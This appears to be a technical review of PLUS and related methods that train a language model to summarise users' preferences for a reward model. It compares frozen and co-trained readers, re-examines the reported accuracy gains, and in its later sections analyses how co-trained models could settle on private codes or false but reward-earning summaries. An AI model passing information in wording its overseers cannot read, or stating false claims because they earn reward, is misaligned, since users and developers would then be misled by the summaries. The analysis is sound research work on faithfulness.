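| Trained, 3B | Static, 3B | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| Static, 3B | Trained, 0.5B | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| Static, 3B | Trained, 3B | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Static, GPT-4o | Trained, 3B | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained, 0.5B | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained, 3B | 69.9 | 62.5 |

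The top three rows are weaker evidence against freezing the reader than they first appear, because Nam and colleagues apparently didn't fit the static reward models to any preferences before freezing them. They don't state whether they did, but an ordinary reward model of the same family, trained on these preferences with no information about the user, got 58.1% on P2 with 0.5 billion parameters and 58.8% with 3 billion. A fitted reader could therefore have ignored every summary and still beaten all three static readers on P2.

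The 42.2% accuracy on the P2 test set is roughly seven standard errors below the 50% expected from random guessing, because with 2,000 pairs the standard error is about one point. A reader could do this badly if it consistently favoured something users tended to dislike, such as very short responses. A reward model whose scoring component has arbitrary weights can easily have such a bias.

If so, these rows show only that a reader that can't predict preferences gives a summariser a poor training signal. A competent frozen reader might still work, and the results from RLPF and POPI suggest that it can, although those systems use different data and measures.

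Nam and colleagues have already trained two reward models that would allow a fairer test. One is PLUS-untrained, the reader in the fourth row. A developer could freeze it and then train the summariser against it. However, it is less than two points more accurate on P2 than the model with no user information, so it may make little use of the summaries.

The more promising candidate for a frozen reader is the oracle, a reward model trained on statements of each simulated user's true preferences. With 0.5 billion parameters, it reached 69.0% on P2 and 71.4% on P4. It has learned to predict a user's choices from a statement that honesty or helpfulness matters most to them, so training against it would reward a summariser for identifying those preferences and stating them plainly. On P4 it is almost ten percentage points more accurate than the co-trained pair of the same size, so a frozen reader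 could do better than co-training. However, statements of real users' true preferences are rarely available. A developer would have to collect some through a survey, as PRISM does, and survey answers may not match people's choices.

The remaining rows are easier to interpret because the reward model trained in all of them. With the 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, training the summariser as well added 9.5 points on P2 and 5.4 on P4. Replacing the small untrained summariser with the much more capable GPT-4o made no real difference on P2 and added two points on P4. GPT-4o presumably had no information that these simulated users differ in only a few qualities, whereas the co-trained summariser could learn this from its rewards. On P4, the co-trained pair beats GPT-4o's summaries by only 1.7 points at the same reward model size, which is within the sampling error for 2,000 test pairs.

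These results are good evidence for training the summariser on feedback from a reader. They don't show whether the reader has to be trained at the same time, because no row reports results for a summariser and reader trained one after the other.

### One turn each or many

Chen and colleagues made that comparison on ELIX, using pairs of 1-billion-parameter models. One pair went through the usual two stages. The other alternated between the stages for several rounds, with nothing to limit how the models adapted to each other. They then tested each summariser with both its fine-tuned chatbot and the original one.

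| Measure | Two stages | Alternating rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average summary length, tokens | 223 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy with the fine-tuned chatbot | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Win rate with the fine-tuned chatbot | 58.1% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy with the original chatbot | 69.4% | 57.8% |
| Win rate with the original chatbot | 52.5% | 17.0% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o, given the user's true persona, judges that the personalised response suits that person better than the response the original chatbot gives without a summary. A rate of 50% means personalisation made no difference.

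The extra rounds brought no benefit with the fine-tuned chatbots, where the small differences are within the margins of error. The alternately trained summaries seriously harmed the original chatbot's responses, and GPT-4o preferred the response written without a summary about five times in six.

Chen and colleagues conclude that letting the models adapt to each other made the summaries useless elsewhere. The result fits that explanation, but the summaries' length could also explain it. They averaged 2,047.95 tokens, just short of 2,048, a common limit on output length, so almost every summary probably ran until it was cut off. Two thousand tokens of rambling could spoil a small chatbot's responses even if every word kept its ordinary meaning. The original chatbot's accuracy also stayed above 50%, so it could still extract some information from the text.

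PLUS differs in ways that may matter here. Its prompts limit summary length, its published runs are short, and its models take much shorter turns. Its summaries improved GPT-4o's predictions, so co-training doesn't always make summaries useless to other readers. Chen and colleagues leave to future work a constrained form of co-training that would limit how far the two models can adapt to each other.

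### Choosing a design

A trained reader fits its summariser better. This matters most when the original reader can't use what the summaries contain, as on Roleplay, where fine-tuning the chatbot on the trained summaries raised accuracy from 54.8% to 72.4%. But Chen and colleagues trained the reader after they had finished training the summariser, so the result isn't evidence for alternating between the two.

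Chen and colleagues' results on AlignX, a large dataset of forum discussions, suggest that freezing the chatbot in the first stage may hurt performance. On the test set that mixes all types of user information, the two-stage system reached 71.1%, compared with 74.6% for a chatbot fine-tuned on the users' raw records. They think part of the gap may come from information the summariser dropped because the frozen chatbot couldn't use it. However, any short summary loses information, so some of the gap would probably remain with a different training schedule.

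If several models will use the summaries, or if the developer expects to replace the reader, a frozen reader is the safer choice. Chen and colleagues tested their summaries on eight chatbots that were not used in training, including commercial ones. The average win rate was 70.8% on ELIX, compared with 55.8% for untrained summaries, and 79.9% on Review, compared with 54.3%. On Roleplay the average was only 52.6%, and the rates for individual chatbots ranged from 37.6% to 62.9%. A strong chatbot may not need the summary. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 had a win rate of 79.4% with the users' raw records and 70.9% with the trained summaries, though the records were about 60 times as long.

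Freezing the reader does not necessarily reduce the memory and computation needed for training. It avoids updating the reader's weights, but a reader that gets no further training may need to be large. In RLPF, Gemini 1.0 Pro read nearly a million summaries per dataset, over 15,000 steps of 64 summaries each. In POPI's first stage on ELIX, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot used each of about 160,000 summaries to score two responses. PLUS, which trains its reader, needs only 40,000 summaries for a full pass through its largest dataset, and the reader can have as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

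The type of reward also limits which frozen readers a developer can use. RLPF needs only the reader's answer to a multiple-choice question, so any chatbot available through a commercial service would work. POPI's reward requires the probability that the reader assigns to a response it didn't write, which many of these services don't provide.

Private codes can develop most easily when the summariser and reward model train together. Suppose the summariser happens to write "balanced" slightly more often about users who choose long responses. A co-trained reward model can learn to associate the word with length. Training then rewards the summariser for using the word about more of those users, which strengthens the association. A frozen reader can't learn the association, so this cycle can't start.

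The summariser can still exploit the frozen reader's associations. If the reader favours long responses whenever a summary contains "balanced", the summariser will earn more reward by describing Ana as balanced, whether or not the description is true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't rule out summaries tailored to one chatbot. Other readers may share some of these associations, particularly readers from the same model family.

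Training the reader only after the summariser has finished training is a middle option. The reader may learn to treat "balanced" as a sign of length, but the summariser can no longer respond by using the word more often. The summaries stay just as useful to other models, although the fine-tuned reader may no longer interpret them as a person would.

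## Judging the gain in preference prediction

Nam and colleagues judge PLUS mainly by the share of held-out choices that its reward model predicts correctly. Random guessing would get half of them right, but a reward model can do better without any information about the user, by giving higher scores to responses that most people like. How much better depends on the test pairs.

An accuracy figure means little unless one knows how a single reward model for all users did on the same pairs. In *CoPL* (2025), a paper on another personalisation method, such a model was right on 74.5% of pairs where two types of simulated user made the same choice, but on 49.9% of pairs where they made opposite choices. Pairs that depend only on personal taste are hard to find outside a simulation. The two responses in each *Personalized RewardBench* test pair differ mainly in how well they suit one particular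 person, yet Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 72 to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic, with no information about that person.

### Where the test pairs come from

Pets, which has equal numbers of simulated cat and dog lovers, is the simplest of the four datasets. Its test set has only 194 pairs.

UltraFeedback is a public collection of chatbot responses with AI-generated ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Poddar and colleagues used these ratings to create simulated users. In UltraFeedback-P2 (P2), one type of user always chooses the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. UltraFeedback-P4 (P4) has four types, one for each rating. Poddar and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both removed the response pairs on which every type agrees. The two types in P2 therefore disagree on every remaining pair, but in P4 three types may still agree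 against the fourth, so a shared model can gain some accuracy by predicting the majority's choice.

PRISM contains the choices of 1,500 real people in 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant wrote a prompt, rated responses from up to four chatbots, and continued the conversation with the one they rated highest. At every later turn, that chatbot gave two responses for them to rate. Two responses from the same chatbot are often similar, so many of these later choices were probably close, which would limit any model's accuracy. Nam and colleagues kept the people who had answered a survey about their preferences and finished all six conversations. They trained on 1,000 of them and held out another 308.

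### Results on simulated users

Nam and colleagues compare PLUS with six other reward models:

- The shared model is an ordinary reward model with no information about the user.
- Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates both the average score that people would give a response and how much their scores vary. It can learn that people disagree about a response but not which side a given user is on.
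- Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, encodes the user's past choices as a vector of 512 numbers.
- The full-history model has the past choices themselves in its prompt.
- PLUS-untrained is a reward model trained on summaries from the reference summariser.
- The oracle receives a true statement of what the simulated user values, such as "This user prefers helpfulness and honesty in the assistant's responses."

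The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models with 0.5 billion parameters. The ranges are 95% intervals over three training runs.

| Reward model | Pets | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 44.15 ± 7.02 | 58.12 ± 0.87 | 53.53 ± 3.27 |
| Distributional | 46.20 ± 10.95 | 58.53 ± 1.74 | 55.22 ± 3.71 |
| VPL | 100 ± 0 | 58.37 ± 0.87 | 54.20 ± 5.84 |
| Full history | 100 ± 0 | 59.62 ± 1.79 | 57.22 ± 0.95 |
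| PLUS-untrained | 96.20 ± 4.13 | 59.90 ± 0.50 | 56.89 ± 1.11 |
| PLUS | 99.80 ± 0.86 | 69.40 ± 2.81 | 62.10 ± 0.69 |
| Oracle | 100 ± 0 | 69.10 ± 0.72 | 70.60 ± 1.93 |

The intervals show how much the result varies across repeated training runs. They don't cover the chance selection of test pairs, which adds a standard error of about one point on P2 and P4. On both datasets, PLUS's lead over PLUS-untrained is much larger than both kinds of error. The lead is similar with 3-billion-parameter reward models, at 7.6 to 10.2 points on P2 and 3.7 to 4.9 on P4, although Nam and colleagues trained each of those models only once.

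The Pets dataset is too easy to show which personalised methods are better. VPL and the full-history model both reach perfect accuracy, and the gap between PLUS-untrained and PLUS is about seven test pairs.

The shared model's 58.1% on P2 is odd, because no shared model should average more than 50% if the two types of user are equally common and disagree on every pair. Poddar and colleagues' shared model got 49.8%. One type probably supplied more of the labels in Nam and colleagues' version, though they don't report the split. PLUS beats guessing on P2 by 19 points, but the shared model gets about eight of those without any personalisation.

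#### Matching the oracle on P2 but not on P4

On P2, PLUS is as accurate as the oracle, which suggests that its summaries give the reward model about as much information as the true statement of what the user values. In P2, that statement is a single fact, because there are only two types of user. Higher accuracy may still be possible, since the oracle is given the quality the user values but still has to work out which response has more of it, and it gets 31% of the pairs wrong.

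On P4, PLUS is 8.5 points behind the oracle and closes only half of the gap between the shared model and the oracle. The summariser might be failing to extract evidence from the user context, or the context might not contain it. Nam and colleagues describe P4 users as valuing a subset of the four qualities, which allows 15 kinds of user. The summariser gets only two to four past choices, each between two options. Two choices can separate at most four kinds of user, and four choices at most 16, and only if every choice is perfectly informative. If the users are this varied, many of the records can't identify the user's type, and no summariser could match the oracle.

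Nam and colleagues also tried listing the four qualities in the summariser's prompt, but accuracy on P4 rose only from 61.8% to 62.7%. This makes it less likely that the summariser was just missing instructions on what to look for. In another experiment, they removed the rejected responses from the user context, and accuracy stayed almost the same, at 68.3% on P2 and 62.5% on P4. That is useful in practice because chatbot users usually see only one response.

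### The "11–77%" improvement

Nam and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy improves by 11–77% over the shared model. The lower figure matches their table, where accuracy on P4 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward model rises from 56.25% to 62.45%, a relative gain of 11% and an absolute gain of 6.2 points.

Nam and colleagues attribute the upper figure, 77%, to Pets, but accuracy there rises from 44.15% to 99.80%, a gain of 55.7 percentage points, or 126% in relative terms. For a relative gain of 77%, the shared model would have needed an accuracy of about 56.4%. The 77% may come from an earlier run, but they don't explain it. They also give the gain on the UltraFeedback datasets as 10.4–17.7% in the text but 11.0–19.4% in the table.

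The corrected figure of 126% would be no more informative, because the shared model is at chance on Pets. With so few test pairs, random guessing can easily score 44% or 56%. For the same performance by PLUS, a baseline of 44% gives a relative gain of 126%, while one of 56% gives 78%. The gains in points on P2 and P4 are a better guide, at 11.3 and 8.6 over the shared model with 0.5 billion parameters.

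### A rerun with a much smaller gain

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran PLUS as a baseline for their own method. Their reward model was also a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but their results were very different.

| Reward model | P2, Nam | P2, Wang | P4, Nam | P4, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 58.1 | 49.9 | 53.5 | 58.4 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 50.2 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
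| Full history | 59.6 | 53.3 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 51.8 | 62.1 | 58.9 |

In the rerun, PLUS beat the shared model by 1.9 points on P2 and 0.5 on P4, and the full-history model did slightly better than PLUS on both. With test sets of 832 and 1,660 pairs, those gains are about the size of the sampling error. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model gave similar results.

The user contexts in the rerun contained enough information to do better. Wang and colleagues' own method, which uses four past choices to adjust some of the reward model's weights, reached 75.4% on P2 and 64.0% on P4.

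The difference has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues built their own versions of the datasets, with fewer training examples (7,516 for P2 and 15,740 for P4, compared with 10,000 and 40,000 originally). At the published batch size, one pass would give about 29 rounds of co-training on P2 and 61 on P4, compared with 39 and 156. Wang and colleagues report using the original code and following the published guidance on settings, but Nam and colleagues warn that co-training may be sensitive to settings such as learning rates. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. One weak rerun doesn't refute the original result, but anyone building such a pair should not count on a ten-point gain until they have seen it on their own data.

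#### Weak competitors

VPL's results vary even more than those of PLUS. Poddar and colleagues reported 74.8% on P2 with a GPT-2 reward model, compared with 58.4% in Nam and colleagues' tests and 50.2% in the rerun. Kim and Kim (2026) offer an explanation in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that on the UltraFeedback datasets VPL can suffer posterior collapse, in which the user vector stops carrying information about the user and the reward model learns to ignore it, leaving a shared model. In both Nam and colleagues' tests and the rerun, VPL's scores are close enough to the shared model's to fit this explanation.

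The full-history model has a different problem. When Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user context, so that it described someone with the opposite preferences, an average of 86% of the model's previously correct predictions stayed the same. The model did use the history in some way, because its training accuracy on P2 was 97%, compared with 48% without the history, but its test accuracy was 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on shortcuts such as which questions the user had asked before.

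Making the full-history model larger doesn't help much. With 7 or 8 billion parameters, Nam and colleagues' versions reached at most 61.8% on P2 and 58.8% on P4. If neither VPL nor the full-history model was learning users' preferences, PLUS's lead over them is weak evidence that text is the best way to represent a user. Comparing PLUS with PLUS-untrained is more informative because the two take the same kind of input and differ only in whether the summariser is trained.

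### Known and new users on PRISM

Nam and colleagues tested the PRISM reward models on known users, whose other conversations were in the training data, and on new users, who were absent from it. For new users, the personalised models still received a few of each person's past choices at test time. In place of the oracle, the researchers used a model that receives the user's survey answers, which rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity.

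| Reward model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Distributional | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Full history | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| PLUS-untrained | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Given survey answers | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS has the highest accuracy on known users and the second lowest on new users. The two most accurate models on new users are the two that have no information about those users.

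These figures have no intervals, but it is easy to estimate the sampling error. For an accuracy p on n test pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 points, so a 95% interval is roughly three points either way. Comparisons between two models on the same pairs are a little different, because only the pairs where one is right and the other wrong affect the result. If that happens on a share d of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). For d between 20% and 40%, this gives 1.4 to 2.0 points.

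By this measure, PLUS's lead of 1.6 points over PLUS-untrained on known users is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Its lead of 3.1 points over the shared model is 1.5 to 2.2 standard errors. Using a larger shared model might give a similar gain. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a shared model with 7 billion parameters reached 64.0% on new PRISM users, about three points more than one with 0.5 billion, though *PEBS* used a different selection of pairs.

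PLUS beats the shared model by 3.1 points on known users but trails it by 3.2 on new ones, and this reversal is harder to dismiss. If both test sets have about 1,000 pairs, the swing of 6.3 points is between 2.2 and 3.2 standard errors. The swing relative to PLUS-untrained is 4.2 points, or 1.5 to 2.1 standard errors. Variation between training runs and the use of several test pairs per person add further uncertainty. The reversal is probably real, but someone should repeat the comparison before basing a theory on it.

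### Why the gain might not carry over to new users

Nam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on new users to the amount of data. They had about 20,000 training examples from 1,000 people, or 20 each. A thousand people may be too few to learn how preferences vary in general, even if 20 examples are enough to learn something about each person. The model with survey answers fits this explanation, since it has no summariser and also did no better than the shared model on new users. One could test the explanation by training on 250, 500 and 1,000 people and checking whether accuracy on new users rises.

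A closely related possibility is that the reward model overfits to the known users, learning to connect details in a person's summary with that person's choices without learning anything that applies to others. Wang and colleagues' full-history models did something similar on P2, but that doesn't show that PLUS did so on PRISM.

Nam and colleagues also suggest that the shared models do well on new users by predicting what the majority likes. Independent evidence suggests that PRISM participants do have a lot in common. When Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of them back two years later to compare chatbots blind, a chatbot fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices did almost as well as one also adapted to each participant's own choices. However, majority preferences can't be the whole explanation, because PLUS's reward model could have learned them too, and PLUS-untrained, which also receives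 a summary, was within a point of the shared model. Co-training seems to have moved predictions away from the majority in cases where the majority was right.

The summariser and the reward model may have developed conventions that work only for the people in the training data. VPL also trains an encoder together with its reward model, and VPL and PLUS have the two lowest scores on new users, but overfitting would produce the same pattern. The summaries of new users helped GPT-4o predict their choices, so they must have contained some information in ordinary language, which is some evidence against the idea that the summariser and reward model rely on such conventions.

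The published results can't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. Researchers could narrow them down by keeping the trained summariser, training a new reward model on its summaries of a different group of people, and testing that model on the 308 new users. If accuracy recovered, the problem was probably in the original reward model rather than the summaries.

### The 72% win rate

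Nam and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer prompts from the new PRISM users twice, once with the user's PLUS summary and once without. The response written with the summary won 72% of the comparisons and the default response won 28%. For GPT-4.1, the split was 69% to 31%. The paper gives the number of prompts as both 616 and 906, but the standard error is below two percentage points either way.

The reward model trained on survey answers, rather than a person, evaluated these responses. It was given the survey answers of the user who had written the prompt. On new users, this model had correctly predicted 62.3% of real choices, slightly fewer than the shared model.

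This makes the 72% surprisingly high. Even if every user would have preferred the response written with their summary, a judge that is right 62.3% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to which response used the summary, would pick that response in only 62.3% of comparisons. To reach 72%, the judge must either be more accurate on these responses than on PRISM's own pairs or tend to favour something that the summaries add. It could be more accurate, since using a summary may make two responses differ more than PRISM's pairs usually do. But the responses were also unfamiliar material for the judge, because PRISM's chatbots were told to stay under 50 words, while GPT-4o's limit was 100.

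The closest test with real people is less encouraging. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also tried chatbots whose prompts contained either their demographic details or a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data. They liked these chatbots less than the one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices. The profiles came from an untrained summariser and the chatbots were Llama models, so PLUS summaries might do better, but nobody has tested this with users.

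The most important missing control is a response written with another user's summary. One of the PLUS summaries describes a user who "prefers detailed, factual answers with supportive examples and clear explanations". Most people would probably like such answers, and the judge might too, whoever the user was. If GPT-4o won 70% of comparisons when given a randomly chosen user's summary, nearly all of the gain would come from better general instructions, whereas if it won only 50%, the gain would depend on having the right person's summary. Nam and colleagues compared the summary only with no summary, so the 72% could include any mixture of the two.

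## Why good predictions do not guarantee plain meaning

If every rerun reproduced PLUS's gain of about ten points on P2, that would show that the summaries help the reward model predict choices, but not that the reward model interprets "prefers detailed answers" as developers do. The training loss would be just as low if the summariser used that phrase for users who prefer brief answers and the reward model interpreted it that way too.

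### Swapping two phrases

Ana likes long responses and Ben likes short ones. The summariser writes "prefers detailed answers" about Ana and "prefers short answers" about Ben. The reward model gives each user's favourite a lead of 1.0, so it predicts each choice with a probability of 73%. Now change the models one at a time:

1. The summariser swaps the two phrases, so that Ana's summary reads "prefers short answers". The reward model hasn't changed and gives the short response a lead of 1.0. The probability of Ana's real choice falls to 27%, and so does Ben's.
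2. The reward model makes the same swap. It now favours long responses when the summary contains "prefers short answers", and short responses when it contains "prefers detailed answers".
3. Both predictions are back at 73%, and each summary earns −0.313, exactly what it earned at the start.

This works for any one-to-one relabelling. Let π be a rule that replaces every summary z with a summary π(z), and never gives two summaries the same replacement. Suppose the new summariser writes π(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and the new reward model's scores satisfy

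r_new(A | π(z)) = r_old(A | z)

If the summariser swaps the meanings of its phrases and the reward model learns the same swap, every term in the loss keeps its value. Five phrases can be matched to five preferences in 120 ways, all with the same loss, and only one of them is plain English. The loss rewards the two models for passing on information about the user, whichever words carry it.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same weakness in image classifiers where one part picks out concepts in the image and a second part predicts a label from them. A driving model can confuse pedestrians with red lights without losing accuracy, because the car has to stop for both. This can happen even when the second part is fixed. The paper shows that when both parts learn, as in co-training, the number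 of unintended solutions can be exponentially large, and training for accurate labels is generally not enough to rule them out.

They don't count a pure swap as an error, though, because the concepts in their models have no names until a person inspects and names them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise treats permuted concepts as equivalent once somebody has renamed them. But the words in a user summary already have meanings, and Ana will rely on those meanings when she reads hers, so a consistent swap is a real failure in a summary.

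### The most that a summary can gain

There is a limit to how much any summary can lower the loss, whether it is in plain English or in code. The limit is the mutual information between the summary and the choice, the same term that appears in Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the loss. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) study this property of logarithmic loss in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. For a choice between two responses, it gives

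average gain ≤ information in the summary about the choice ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The gain here is measured against the best possible reader without a summary, and the information is what the summary adds once the reader has the prompt and both responses. Both are measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A choice between two responses involves at most one bit of uncertainty, so the upper limit is ln 2 nats per pair. The limit is often lower because users tend to agree. If 80 users in 100 choose the same response, the uncertainty is only 0.50 nats, and no summary can gain more than that on average.

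Relabelling the summaries leaves their mutual information unchanged, so a code has the same limit on prediction as ordinary wording. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing. It proposes measuring how much information a restricted class of readers can extract, rather than mutual information. By that measure, a coded summary could give 0.693 nats to the reward model that trained with it and none to the user.

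### One bit is enough for Pets

Without a summary, even the best reader can only guess whether a Pets user prefers cats or dogs, which gives an average loss of 0.693. A summary that reveals the user's type can bring that loss almost to zero. The two types are equally common, so revealing the type takes one bit, which any two distinguishable phrases can carry.

The summariser could write "prefers short answers" about every cat lover and "prefers long answers" about every dog lover. Once the reward model learned to favour text about cats whenever the summary mentioned short answers, its accuracy could reach 100%, even though none of the summaries would mention an animal and most might be wrong about length.

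The example is fairly realistic. Nam and colleagues report that their untrained summariser described one Pets user as someone who "prefers short, factual information". They present this as a mistake, because the summary described the user's preferred style instead of their preferred animal. But if such descriptions were slightly more common for cat lovers, the reward model could lower its loss by treating them as a sign that the user prefers cats.

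### What the KL penalty charges for a code

The KL penalty depends on wording, but it is too small here to rule out the Pets code. Suppose the reference summariser writes each phrase half the time, regardless of which animal the user prefers. Under the code, the summariser always writes "prefers short answers" about a cat lover, so the phrase's probability doubles and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.007 from the reward, against a possible gain of 0.693. At β = 0.001, the better setting for Pets, it subtracts 0.0007.

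The largest possible gain in prediction, from chance to certainty, would offset the penalty for 69 nats of divergence at β = 0.01 and 693 nats at β = 0.001. In a 65-token summary, the divergence at β = 0.01 is roughly 1 nat per token, enough to make every token nearly three times as probable as before. At β = 0.001 it is roughly 11 nats per token, enough to make every token more than 40,000 times as probable.

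With penalties this small, a summary could even identify a person. If the reference summariser used 1,000 wordings equally often, reserving one for each of the 1,000 PRISM users in the training data would produce a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is again a deduction of 0.007 at β = 0.001. Such a code would help the reward model with known users but not with new ones, which may explain PLUS's results on PRISM.

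The penalty can still decide between two wordings that predict equally well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the formula for the best possible summariser when the reward stays fixed:

new probability of z ∝ reference probability of z × exp(reward of z / β)

The reference summariser acts as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. If two summaries earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probability unchanged. Suppose the reference summariser, given a cat lover's record, makes "prefers cats" 1,000 times as probable as "prefers short answers". If both earn the same reward, that ratio stays the same after training, so the trained summariser still strongly favours the plain wording.

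The trouble is how small an advantage in reward reverses this. At β = 0.01, the code draws level if its reward is 0.069 higher, which is what it would gain by raising the probability of the user's choice from 80% to 86%. At β = 0.001, going from 80% to 80.6% is enough. With such small values, the penalty is little more than a tie-breaker. (In co-training the rewards also keep changing, so the formula describes where the summariser is heading at a given moment.)

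The KL penalty also doesn't apply to the reward model. If the untrained summariser already mentions short answers more often when describing cat lovers, the reward model can learn that association. The summariser's wording doesn't need to change, so the KL penalty for this code is zero.

An older experiment illustrates the penalty's effect. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener, training alongside it, could pick the right one. The speaker began as an image-captioning model and was fine-tuned on the listener's success. Without a KL penalty, the trained listener chose correctly 82% of the time on the harder pictures, but people given the same descriptions did so only 62% of the time. With the penalty, the figures were 79% and 69%. The penalty halved the gap between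 the listener and people, but people still did worse than the 78% they had scored with the original model's captions. It also helped more with grammar than with truth. One description changed from repetitions of "camping" to "mike is sitting on the tent", which was grammatical but wrong about where Mike was sitting.

### Both models start from ordinary English

A code is possible, and the KL penalty does little to discourage it, but training won't necessarily find one. Both models start as language models that already connect "prefers cats" with text about cats. As soon as the summariser writes the phrase about the right users, the reward model can make some use of it, and training reinforces that usage. To reach a swapped code, training would have to pass through a stage where the two models attach different meanings to the phrases. When only the summariser had swapped its phrases, Ana's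 reward fell from −0.313 to −1.313, and training pushes away from changes like that.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) formalises this with a tiny game. One player sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The other player reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the button matches the shape, whatever the message was, so they earn the same reward if they swap the meanings of the two messages as if they use them plainly.

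Let w be the probability that the writer sends the plainly correct message, and u the probability that the reader pushes the button the message names. If both players follow the gradient of the average reward in small steps, w changes in proportion to u − 1/2, and u in proportion to w − 1/2. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings end up swapped if w + u starts below 1. A reader that follows messages 70% of the time will therefore learn to do the opposite if the writer starts out correct 20% of the time, but will end up with the plain meaning if the writer starts at 40%. Two players that both start above 50% always keep the plain meaning.

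The result supports the reply, since a pretrained summariser and reward model should both start above 50% for a word like "cats". Learning speeds matter too. If the reader learns 18 times as fast as the writer, the ratio of the learning rates in PLUS, the same calculation gives the writer's distance from 50% about four times as much weight as the reader's. The writer that started at 40% would then lead the reader to adopt the swapped meaning. PLUS uses far more complicated models and optimisers, but the toy model suggests that how the summariser uses words before this training matters more than how the reward model initially understands them.

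PLUS also provides some evidence that the reward model uses the plain meaning of the summaries. The published summary of a Pets user from the trained summariser names cats explicitly. When Nam and colleagues tested the trained summariser and reward model on new users who preferred rabbits or birds, accuracy was 93.7%. If the summaries had merely used one code phrase for cats and another for dogs, accuracy should have been near 50%. The untrained summariser's 85.8% was not clearly worse, as both figures have margins of about ten points. PRISM summaries also helped GPT-4o, which had no chance to learn a code. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 77.3% on conversations about values, and from 52.2% to 73% on controversial topics.

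This makes a wholesale swap of everyday words unlikely in a short run, but it gives much less reassurance about words that have no bearing on the choice. In ordinary English, "prefers short answers" doesn't indicate whether someone likes cats or dogs, so the reader in the toy game starts at exactly 50%, and the phrase has no plain meaning on that question to counteract a change. If the writer happens to use the phrase for cat lovers 52% of the time, w + u is 1.02, and training amplifies the accident until the phrase stands for cats.

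In Pets, competition from a better phrase should hold such a code back. Once "prefers cats" has raised the probability of the user's choice to 95%, the pull on the reward model is 0.05, a tenth of its strength at 50%, so a second signal can add little. On PRISM, where accuracy stays near 60%, much of the loss remains and the pull stays strong. Some of the information that would reduce the loss may also be hard to put into words. Codes therefore seem more likely on difficult data from real people than on clean simulated datasets, where researchers can most easily check for them.

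Plain wording isn't always the simplest thing to learn, either. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' examples, a classifier has to say whether two handwritten digits add up to an odd number. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. The classifier can get all of these right without recognising the digits, by marking each one as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second mark from the first. This shortcut fails on even-odd pairs. A summariser trained only on cats and dogs could similarly treat "likes cats" and "dislikes dogs" as the same statement, which would matter when a response was about rabbits.

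Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* that agents pretrained to produce natural language could still drift radically from it when rewarded only for success at a task. Those agents came from an earlier generation of models, and a few dozen rounds of low-rank training may well be too little to make a modern model drift that far. Longer training, which Nam and colleagues suggest as a remedy for underfitting, would increase the risk.

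### Three ways to predict well

Suppose Ana likes cats and long answers. Each summary in the table could help the reward model predict that she will choose a response about cats.

| Outcome | Summary | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A true claim, used as written | "Prefers cats" | Higher scores for text about cats |
| A false claim that predicts well | "Prefers short answers" | Higher scores for text about cats |
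| A true claim, used for something else | "Prefers long answers" | Higher scores for text about cats |

If the effects are equally strong, so are the rewards. Only the first summary is faithful.

A false claim can also lead to good predictions without any code. If the summariser invented "owns two cats" for Ana, any reader, including a frozen one, could take it literally and still make the right prediction. Switching away from co-training would therefore not remove this kind of error.

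*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a similar gap in systems where one model describes another model's internal activations in text and a third model reconstructs the activations from that text. The training objective does not distinguish between claims that lead to the same reconstruction. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if reversing it makes the reconstruction worse, and sorts claims by whether they are grounded and whether they are true. Grounded but false claims correspond to the second row of the table, and Dingeto found them in small co-trained systems. Ungrounded claims do not affect the result, so in user summaries the reward would neither increase nor reduce their number.

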